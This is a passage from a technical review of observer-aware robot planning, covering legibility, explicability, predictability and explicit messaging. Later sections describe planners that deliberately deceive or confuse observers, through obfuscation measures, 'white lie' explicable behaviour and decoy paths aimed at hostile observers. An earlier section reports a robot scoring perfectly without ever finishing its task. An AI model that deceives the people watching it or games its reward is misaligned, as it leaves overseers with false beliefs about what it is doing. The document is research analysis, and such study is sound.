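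Some of the robot's extra moves in the legibility tasks look strange. Before setting off through the hidden area towards the left goal, the robot visits the leftmost visible cell several times. Each visit raises the observer's belief in that goal, because she is a closed-world observer and takes each one as further evidence for it. A person might instead think the robot was stuck, like the robot that shuttled between two squares in the legibility example. When the hidden stretch is short, the robot doesn't make these repeated visits, because it can end the observer's doubt sooner by reaching the goal.

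### When the robot never arrives

A *proper policy* is one that reaches an end state with certainty. Rewarding an agent only for the observer's beliefs doesn't always produce one. In the action-predictability maze, the robot scored perfectly without finishing. It stopped in a corner and kept trying to move down. The observer, who couldn't see it, thought it was probably in a corridor where down was the obvious move, so she correctly predicted "down" every time.

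Legibility caused a milder version of the same problem. Once the observer is nearly certain of the goal, the penalty for each further step is close to zero, so the robot has little incentive to finish quickly, and the planner had difficulty finding a proper policy. In both cases, Lepers and colleagues added the ordinary task reward, which includes a small penalty for every move.

They prove that this remedy works in general when later rewards aren't discounted. If every step before the end carries at least some fixed penalty, a policy that might never finish has an infinite expected penalty, so the planner will avoid it. Making the reward at each step negative isn't enough, because if the penalty starts at 0.1 and halves at each step, even an endless trace has a total penalty of only 0.2.

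Explicability worked without the task reward in these mazes, because a robot whose behaviour looks normal also arrives on time. State predictability did too, but the researchers had proved in 2024 that it can lead to policies that never finish. Action predictability also worked without the task reward in a smaller maze that had no open room. A designer can't tell from the measure alone whether it is safe to leave out the task reward, so including a small penalty per move is a precaution with little downside.

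With the extension, the value problem is still PSPACE-complete for a Bayesian observer and a limited number of steps, under the same condition on the reward.

### Adding messages

A robot can also tell people what it is doing. In *Observer-Aware Planning with Implicit and Explicit Communication*, Miura and Zilberstein (2024) let the agent send a message with each action, usually with a penalty for doing so. In one example, a robot sorts rubbish but often drops items into the wrong bin. Someone who sees a nappy land in the compost can't tell whether the robot missed the right bin or classifies nappies as compostable, unless the robot sends a message naming the bin it intended.

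The observer assumes that the robot sends a true message with probability α, a false one with probability ε, and no message otherwise. In the experiments, α was 0.4 and ε was 0.1. Suppose a maze has five possible goals, each either blue or green and either square or round. The robot's movements have ruled out two of them and left A, C and E equally likely. A and C are green, and E is blue. The message "green" is four times as likely when the goal is green as when it is blue, so the probabilities of A and C rise from 0.33 to 0.44 each, and that of E falls to 0.11. If C is square and A is round, a second message, "square", makes C four times as likely as A.

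Miura and Zilberstein use a similar example to show the value of combining the two channels. Their robot waits to send "green" until its movements have ruled out a third green goal. But in their formula a message multiplies the odds by the same factor whenever the robot sends it, so waiting doesn't change the observer's final belief. Waiting could still help if the robot might turn out not to need the message. The formula also treats repeated messages as independent evidence. Sending "green" three times would multiply the odds by 64, although a person would probably learn little from the second and third messages.

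The value problem remains PSPACE-complete. Messages also enlarge the search, since nine movements and five message options (including silence) give 45 combinations at each step. Miura and Zilberstein's planner therefore chooses the message and the movement separately, which lets it quickly stop exploring a false message without trying it with every movement. They compared this with the ordinary search on 60 random mazes and 30 sorting problems, using 10,000 simulations per step. Separating the choices helped most clearly in the sorting problems. It made less difference in the mazes, and rarely made results worse.

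In all these examples, the observer doesn't consider that the robot might be modelling her. The researchers leave open how much more of this nested reasoning a planner needs, and they recommend testing the observer model with people.

### Scoring actions without tracking beliefs

The *policy-legible MDP* avoids most of this computation by giving the observer no memory. Faria, Melo and Paiva (2025), in *Teammates, Am I Clear?*, describe the method, which they had introduced in 2024. The reward for taking action a in state x is the probability that someone who saw only that state and action would give to the true goal:

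legible reward = P(a in x | true goal) / Σ P(a in x | g), where the sum is over all possible goals g, taken as equally likely.

The reward depends only on the current state and action, so this is an ordinary MDP, which standard methods can solve in polynomial time. The paper then drops the denominator as a simplification, but this must be a slip. In the earlier office example, with the denominator, the shared corridor scores 0.50 and the turn to the coffee side scores 0.95. Without it, they would score 0.60 and 0.38, so the uninformative corridor would score higher.

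An observer with no memory judges each step on its own, so it can't stay convinced of the robot's goal. In the grid example used for legibility, suppose the robot takes two steps right and then one step up towards its goal. With β = 1, an observer who remembers all three steps is 99% sure of the goal. The step up on its own scores only 0.62, because a robot heading for the rival goal might well go up too. The robot is therefore still rewarded for signalling after any real observer has understood. Unlike the OAMDP robot at the junction, it can't base its choice on what the observer has already seen.

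Faria and colleagues tested whether this cruder measure still helps a team. Two agents had to collect six food items on a grid in a set order, and neither could pick up an item alone. Only the leader knew the order, so the follower had to infer each next item from the leader's movements. The leader followed either an ordinary optimal policy or a legible one, trained as the best response to a teammate with the optimal policy. They used seven grid sizes, with 250 simulations for each type of leader.

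The follower identified the next item sooner with the legible leader on every grid. The advantage was at most about one step per item on grids up to 8×8, and about 8 to 17 steps on the larger ones. The paper reports p = 0.08 for the smallest grid and calls the result significant, but its test statistic corresponds to about 0.008, so a zero is probably missing.

The advantage was smaller for completing the task. Teams with a legible leader finished in significantly fewer steps on five of the seven grids and were nearly equal to the other teams on the remaining two, such as 38 steps against 39 on the smallest grid. Even where the difference was significant, the reported statistics imply that a randomly chosen run with a legible leader beat a randomly chosen run with an optimal leader only 57% to 60% of the time. The equivalent figure for inferring the next item on the three largest grids is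 75% to 79%.

In a second task, two hunters had to catch seven prey that always moved away from them. On a 10×10 grid, the team with the legible leader needed about 90 steps and the other team about 113 (p < 0.001). On 15×15 and 20×20 grids, the two teams took about the same time, although on the 15×15 grid the legible leader's follower still identified the next prey sooner. Faria and colleagues suggest that on a large grid the prey have time to group together while the leader is signalling. They propose a leader that signals while the prey are scattered and switches to the optimal policy when groups start to form.

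The followers in both tasks were programs that inferred the leader's goal by Bayes' rule. A person might infer the goal less accurately from the same movements, or might remember earlier movements and need fewer signals.

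## Partial views, mismatched models and hidden goals

Even a robot whose actions always succeed can be hard to plan for if the observer misses some of them or is wrong about the robot's surroundings. Lepers and colleagues combined unobserved actions with chance outcomes. The research described here excludes chance and focuses on what the observer sees and knows.

### Acting so that an observer finds the goal

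MacNally, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2018), in *Action Selection for Transparent Planning*, begin with an observer who sees every action and is unsure only of the robot's goal. The robot aims to make her recognise that goal. To plan this, it needs an *observer stereotype*, made up of her prior for each goal and a goal-recognition program that turns observed actions into probabilities.

The planner counts its goal as conveyed once

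P(true goal) ≥ 1/n + P(most likely other goal),

where n is the number of goals the observer considers. With two goals, the true one needs a probability of 0.75. With four, it needs between 0.44 and 0.63, depending on how she divides the rest. Until then, the planner prefers actions that bring her belief close to certainty early. It measures closeness by the Euclidean distance that Miura and Zilberstein also use.

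The robot doesn't have to work on its task while it is communicating. In one example, its goal is to spell BASH with lettered blocks, but the observer thinks it might be spelling HABS. The most efficient way to start either word is to lift the H and put it on the table, so she couldn't infer the goal from that move. The robot picks up the S instead, which is a sensible first move only for BASH, and goes on to stack ASH. If the observer still seems unconvinced, the robot can take the A off and put it back. MacNally and colleagues compare this to an experiment in which an adult kept bumping into a closed cupboard to show a toddler that they wanted to put something inside. Once the observer has understood, the robot can switch to an ordinary planner and finish the job.

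The goal-recognition program that their planner assumes compares two costs for each goal:

P(prefix | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(β × (cost with the prefix − cost without it))).

The first cost is that of the best plan for G that contains the observed actions in order, and the second is that of the best plan that doesn't. If following the prefix saves 2 units of cost on the way to a goal, the likelihood is 0.88 with β = 1. If it wastes 2 units, the likelihood is 0.12. (The paper prints the formula with the sign reversed, which would favour the goals that the actions serve worst, contrary to its own description.)

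MacNally and colleagues compared the transparent planner with LAMA, a standard planner that simply pursues the goal, on 184 problems from nine domains. They counted the actions each planner needed to convey the goal to a simulated observer. When the transparent planner faced the kind of observer it had planned for, it needed on average 44% to 85% as many actions as LAMA, depending on the domain. It needed fewer actions on 141 problems and more on one.

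They then changed the observer but not the planner's model of it. The new observer judged each goal by how many of its *landmarks* it had seen, which are actions that every plan for that goal must include. Now the transparent planner was faster on only 30 problems and slower on 56, and in one domain it needed nearly twice as many actions as LAMA. Stacking and unstacking the same block had worked on the first observer, but it delayed the landmarks that the second one counted. MacNally and colleagues acknowledge that their planner overfits to observers that reason about cost. No people took part, so it is unclear which of the two observer programs is closer to a human observer.

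### Counting the goals that remain possible

An observer may also see only part of what the robot does. Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2019), in *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments*, define legibility and its opposite for this case without using probabilities. Their *controlled observability planning problem* has four parts:

- the planning domain, meaning the facts that can be true or false, the actions and the starting state;
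- a set of candidate goals, including the true one;
- a set of observations;
- a function O(a, s′), which gives the single observation that results when action a leads to state s′.

Different actions can produce the same observation. The observer knows the whole problem except which goal is the true one, and she receives the observations instead of seeing the actions. Her belief is the set of states the world could be in. After an observation o, it becomes

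new belief = {s′ : some action a leads from a state in the old belief to s′, and O(a, s′) = o}.

Let N be the number of candidate goals that hold in at least one state of the observer's final belief. A plan that achieves the true goal is *k-ambiguous* if N ≥ k and *j-legible* if N ≤ j.

The paper's example is a port where the observer's informants report that a crate was loaded or that cargo arrived, but not which crate or what cargo. In a small version, the port holds one red crate and is about to receive another, either blue or green. The port has to load the red crate and take in the delivery. The observer wants to know which crate is on the ship.

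| Plan | States possible at the end | Crates that might be aboard |
|---|---|---|
| Load, then receive | Red aboard and blue in port; red aboard and green in port | 1 |
| Receive, then load | Red aboard and blue in port; blue aboard and red in port; red aboard and green in port; green aboard and red in port | 3 |

Both plans have two actions and the same result, but the first is 1-legible and the second is 3-ambiguous. When the port loads first, the observer can work out the crate's colour because she knows there was only one crate to load.

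N depends only on the final belief, because Kulkarni and colleagues assume that the observer receives all the observations after the plan is finished. Their measure therefore does not reward revealing the goal early, which Dragan and Srinivasa's score was designed to do. This means that an example in Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018), an earlier version of the paper, doesn't fit the definition. A robot can assemble chairs, which have a seat, a back and legs, or tables, which have a surface and legs. The observer learns what type of part the robot is holding, and the paper suggests that the robot should pick up the seat or the back first to show that it is making a chair. This would help someone watching live, but the order makes no difference to an observer who gets the full list of parts at the end.

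Counting goals also ignores how likely each one is. An adversary who can't rule out three goals may still be almost sure of one, especially if she can run the robot's planner herself and see which goal leads to the observations she received. Kulkarni and colleagues address this with a program that picks a random set of k goals, including the true one, then picks one of those k at random and plans as if it were the true goal. The program then looks for a plan that reaches the true goal but produces the same observations. They argue that even an adversary with unlimited computing power can then identify the true goal with a probability of at most 1/k. This bound requires the k goals to be equally likely beforehand. An adversary who already gives the true goal a probability of 0.9 can guess it correctly nine times out of ten, even if she learns nothing from the observations.

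They also define versions for an observer who knows the goal and wants to work out the actions. An *ℓ-diverse* plan hides the actions by producing observations that fit at least ℓ plans for the goal, any two of which are at least a distance d apart. An *m-similar* plan reveals them by producing observations that fit at least m plans, all within a distance d of one another. Since m must be at least 2, observations that fit exactly one plan don't qualify, although they would reveal the actions completely. These definitions resemble predictability, except that the observer infers past actions instead of future ones.

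Deciding whether a suitable plan exists is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory needed can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. This is harder than the PSPACE-complete value problem for OAMDPs with a limited number of steps. With f facts there are 2^f possible states, and the observer's belief can be any set of them. Eight facts give 256 states and about 10⁷⁷ possible beliefs.

In tests on three standard planning domains, the observer learned only the type of each action, such as "pick up", and not which object it involved. Plans that left at least three goals possible were 21% to 28% longer than the optimal plans. Legible plans were 15% to 29% longer, but the requirement for legibility was easy to meet, since a plan only had to rule out one goal of three. Finding either kind of plan took two to four minutes on average, compared with at most a few seconds for an optimal plan. Kulkarni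 and colleagues left out 25 of the 150 problems because the planner ran out of time on them.

### Translating a plan into the observer's task

The observer at the port misses details, but nothing she believes about the port is false. Persiani and Hellström allow the observer's model of the task to differ from the robot's. They describe a scout robot searching a building filled with toxic gas while a commander follows its position on a map. The robot's sensors detect obstacles that the map doesn't show. A route that avoids the other rooms makes the robot's destination obvious on the commander's map, but in the real building it crosses some of the obstacles and takes more effort.

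The method uses a function T, which translates the robot's task, plan and goals into the observer's version of them. The planner computes legibility from the translated version and cost from the original. The method assumes that every plan has exactly one valid counterpart in the observer's version. This excludes plans that the observer would think impossible. The robot would have to correct her model before using one of those.

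For each goal, they calculate how efficient the observed actions are:

R = cost of the best plan / cost of the best plan that contains the observed actions.

R is 1 if the actions fit an optimal plan and falls towards zero as they become more wasteful. The likelihood of the actions given the goal is proportional to exp(R/τ). A small τ makes the observer more sensitive to waste, as a large β does in the noisy-rational model.

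In the grid example used for legibility, both goals are six steps from the start. If the robot first steps to the right, the best plan that begins this way takes six steps to the true goal and eight to the rival, so R is 1 for the true goal and 0.75 for the rival. With equal priors and τ = 0.1, the probability of the true goal is 1 / (1 + e^(−2.5)), or 0.92. With τ = 1 it is only 0.56, and nothing the robot does could raise it above 0.73, because the two values of R can't differ by more than 1. Persiani and Hellström don't report their value of τ.

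They score each prefix by *cross-entropy*, which compares the observer's probabilities with a distribution that puts everything on the true goal. In this case it simplifies to

cross-entropy = −log P(true goal | prefix).

The cross-entropy is zero when the observer is certain of the true goal and grows as her probability for that goal falls. The legibility of a plan is a weighted average of this value over the plan's prefixes, and the experiments weight all prefixes equally. Since a lower cross-entropy means a more legible plan, the paper must convert it into a score that rises with legibility, but doesn't explain how. The results are ratios of this score, so a gain of 1.5 doesn't mean that the observer's probability for the true goal rose by half.

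To find a legible plan, they use existing software. A *diverse planner*, which produces many different plans for one goal, supplies the candidates. The program translates each candidate into the observer's version and picks the one with the highest value of

legibility − w × plan length,

where w sets the penalty for long plans. No specialised planner is needed, but the result can only be as good as the best candidate.

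The tests covered nine domains, with ten problems each and four possible goals per problem. With 200 candidates and no penalty, legibility averaged 1.54 times that of the optimal plan, and plan length averaged 2.09 times. These ratios fell to 1.16 and 1.36 with w = 0.01, and to 1.01 and 1.00 with w = 0.1, so the larger penalty removed nearly all of the legibility gain along with the extra length. Without a penalty, increasing the candidates from 100 to 200 lengthened plans more than it improved legibility, raising the length ratio from 1.47 to 2.09 and the legibility ratio from 1.43 to 1.54.

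These averages hide large differences between domains. The table shows the results with 200 candidates for an observer who sees every action.

| Domain | Legibility, no penalty | Length, no penalty | Legibility, w = 0.01 | Length, w = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | 3.08 | 3.21 | 1.43 | 1.17 |
| Blocks-world | 2.44 | 6.24 | 1.24 | 2.54 |
| Grid | 1.03 | 1.35 | 1.00 | 1.22 |

With a small penalty, logistics plans kept a useful part of the legibility gain and were only slightly longer than necessary. In blocks-world, even the penalised plans were two and a half times as long as necessary. In the grid domain, the robot took longer routes and gained almost no legibility. Blocks-world also strongly affects the averages. Across all levels of missing information, the published figures for the separate domains average 1.43 for legibility and 1.86 for length. Without blocks-world, they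 average 1.31 and 1.36.

Persiani and Hellström report that in blocks-world and logistics, repeating actions in a loop could raise legibility indefinitely. The ratio R may be partly responsible, since Masters and Sardina found that such ratios favour distant goals when a robot wastes time. Suppose the true goal is 12 steps away, a rival is 4 steps away, and the robot walks an 8-step loop back to its starting point. R falls to 12/20 for the true goal and to 4/12 for the rival. With τ = 0.1, the observer's probability for the true goal rises from 0.50 to 0.94.

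The tests also used only a narrow range of translations. The function T randomly deleted between 0% and 80% of the actions and their details, so the simulated observer knew less than the robot but, unlike the commander with the incomplete map, never believed anything false. As deletion increased from 0% to 80%, the legibility gain fell from 3.08 to 1.15 in logistics but rose from 1.00 to 1.16 in a domain about detecting computer intrusions. Persiani and Hellström conclude that a robot's legibility gain in a new domain is hard to predict. They did not test people, and they leave open whether their measure matches human judgment.

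### Reversing the objective

A planner that can raise an observer's belief in the true goal can also lower it. MacNally and colleagues note that their planner could hide a goal if it aimed for a different belief, though they found it hard to think of a case where this would matter if the observer never acts. Sreedharan and colleagues define two measures of concealment within their Bayesian framework. The first is deception:

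deception(prefix) = −P(agent's model | prefix).

The score is highest, at zero, when the observer gives the agent's true model no probability at all. The second is obfuscation, the *entropy* of her beliefs:

obfuscation(prefix) = −Σ P(h | prefix) × log₂ P(h | prefix), where the sum is over every hypothesis h, including M0.

Entropy measures the observer's uncertainty in bits. It is 0 when she is certain of one hypothesis, 1 when two are equally likely, and 1.58 when three are. Unlike k-ambiguity, it takes the probabilities into account. Probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 leave three goals possible, but their entropy is only 0.16 bits.

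For the open-world manager watching the robot on its coffee run, the four opening moves give these values:

| Opening move | P(coffee) | P(mail) | P(M0) | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S, shared corridor | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 1.06 |
| C, coffee side | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.44 |
| M, mail side | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.44 |
| D, long detour | 0.09 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.43 |

Taking the shared corridor obfuscates the most, although it is the most ordinary thing the robot could do. Turning to the mail side deceives the most because it leaves the least probability on coffee. It has the same entropy as turning to the coffee side because the manager is equally sure of the robot's goal in both cases, even though the mail-side turn makes the manager sure of the wrong one.

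The detour has the lowest entropy of the four moves, yet it would baffle the manager most. She is 91% sure of M0, and the formula treats this like confidence in any other hypothesis. But M0 means only that her list is wrong. If it stood for eight equally likely errands she hadn't thought of, her uncertainty among them would add 0.91 × 3 bits, bringing the total to about 3.2 bits. Sreedharan and colleagues avoid this problem by listing behaviour that raises the probability of M0 as a separate way to confuse an observer. The detour also scores almost as high for deception as the turn to the mail side, even though it doesn't make the manager believe in any particular false errand.

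### Explicable behaviour as a white lie

A robot can deceive an observer without intending to conceal anything. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that planning for explicability is most relevant when the observer's hypotheses don't include the robot's true model, because otherwise the robot could just follow its best plan. When the robot behaves as the observer's false model predicts, it gives her more reason to believe that model. They suggest that this could count as a white lie, since it is meant to make the interaction easier and involves no malice.

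The false belief can do harm even when the agent means well. Suppose a rescue robot knows of a new opening in a wall but takes the long way round because the commander's old map shows the wall as solid. The commander sees nothing odd, so if she later has to send a medic to the same room, she will send the medic the long way too.

The deception score is the same for this white lie as for honest behaviour. If the true model isn't among the observer's hypotheses, its probability is zero whatever the robot does, so every plan gets the maximum score, including the one the robot would have followed with nobody watching. A more useful score would measure how much the behaviour strengthens the observer's belief in the false model.

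Sreedharan and colleagues propose a stricter version of explicability, in which the robot considers only plans that are optimal in its own model and picks the one that best fits the observer's expectations. They call this a lie by omission. The robot has good reason to follow the plan anyway, but it leaves her mistake uncorrected. Conforming to her expectations never requires the robot to choose a plan that is worse in its own model, which is also true under Hanni and colleagues' limit when δ is 1.

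This rule would forbid many of the plans that make a robot easier to understand. In the 2016 driving study, it would have ruled out about half of the planner's more explicable plans. If the robot has only one optimal plan, it must follow that plan and either surprise the observer or explain itself. The rule also doesn't ensure that the observer's beliefs are correct. If the long way round and the opening were equally good routes for the rescue robot, it could still take the long way, and the commander would not find out about the opening.

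### Friendly and unfriendly observers

A robot sometimes needs to inform one observer while keeping another uninformed. *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2019) shows that a planner can do both at once if it knows what each observer can sense and what each knew beforehand. One of the paper's two methods finds the best plan of a fixed length, and the other searches for any plan that reaches chosen levels of legibility and obfuscation. At the port, a friend might see the colour of each crate, while an adversary learns only that a crate was loaded. If the port receives its delivery first and then loads the red crate, the friend knows which crate is aboard, but the adversary still has three possibilities.

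Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, apply the idea to motion. Each observer sees only one region of the robot's surroundings and has a *motive* between −1 for hostile and 1 for friendly. Using Dragan and Srinivasa's legibility score, computed only from the part of the path that each observer sees, they look for the trajectory that maximises

Σ motive × legibility over friendly observers + Σ |motive| × (1 − legibility) over unfriendly ones.

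The planner can deal with an unfriendly observer by making a decoy goal look likely or by keeping the robot out of the observer's sight.

Limited views matter even with a single friendly observer. In one simulation, a path designed to be legible to someone who could see everything scored only 0.33, because its exaggerated curve took the robot away from the area the observer was watching. A straight line scored 0.44, and a path planned for the observer's actual view scored 0.45.

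When a friendly and an adversarial observer had partly overlapping views, the planner could make its path more legible to the friend than to the adversary. A straight path scored 0.44 for legibility to both. The decoy path raised the friend's score to 0.54 and lowered the adversary's to 0.29. The path that avoided the adversary's region also scored 0.54 for the friend, but 0 for the adversary.

That zero comes from Yammanuru and colleagues' convention that an observer who never sees the robot gives its true goal a probability of zero. A Bayesian observer would instead keep her prior, which would be a third for three equally likely goals, or update it if she could learn something from the robot's absence, as the observer in Lepers and colleagues' maze did. The convention therefore makes hiding look more effective than it is.

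When two observers see the same things and reason in the same way, no path can separate them. They share one legibility score L, and the objective becomes

|unfriendly motive| + (friendly motive − |unfriendly motive|) × L.

The robot should then be as legible as possible if the friendly motive is stronger, and as illegible as possible if the unfriendly one is. The simulations in which one observer's view lies inside the other's come close to this case. With motives of 1 and −0.25, the planner's path lowered the friend's score from 0.43 to 0.39 and the adversary's from 0.44 to 0.40, compared with going straight. It scored 0.54 on the stated objective, worse than the straight line's 0.57. The planner probably missed the better path because it optimises a different function, which rewards making the decoy goal look likely. With motives of 0.25 and −1, misleading both observers was the right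 choice, and the planner's path scored 0.72, better than the straight line's 0.68.

The planner's legible paths also became more extreme the longer it ran, as in Dragan and Srinivasa's first experiments, and Yammanuru and colleagues simply stopped it after 1,000 rounds. All their observers are simulated and stay in one place, and the robot knows exactly what each one can see. The researchers also expect a decoy to lose its effect with repetition, since an adversary may learn to recognise it.
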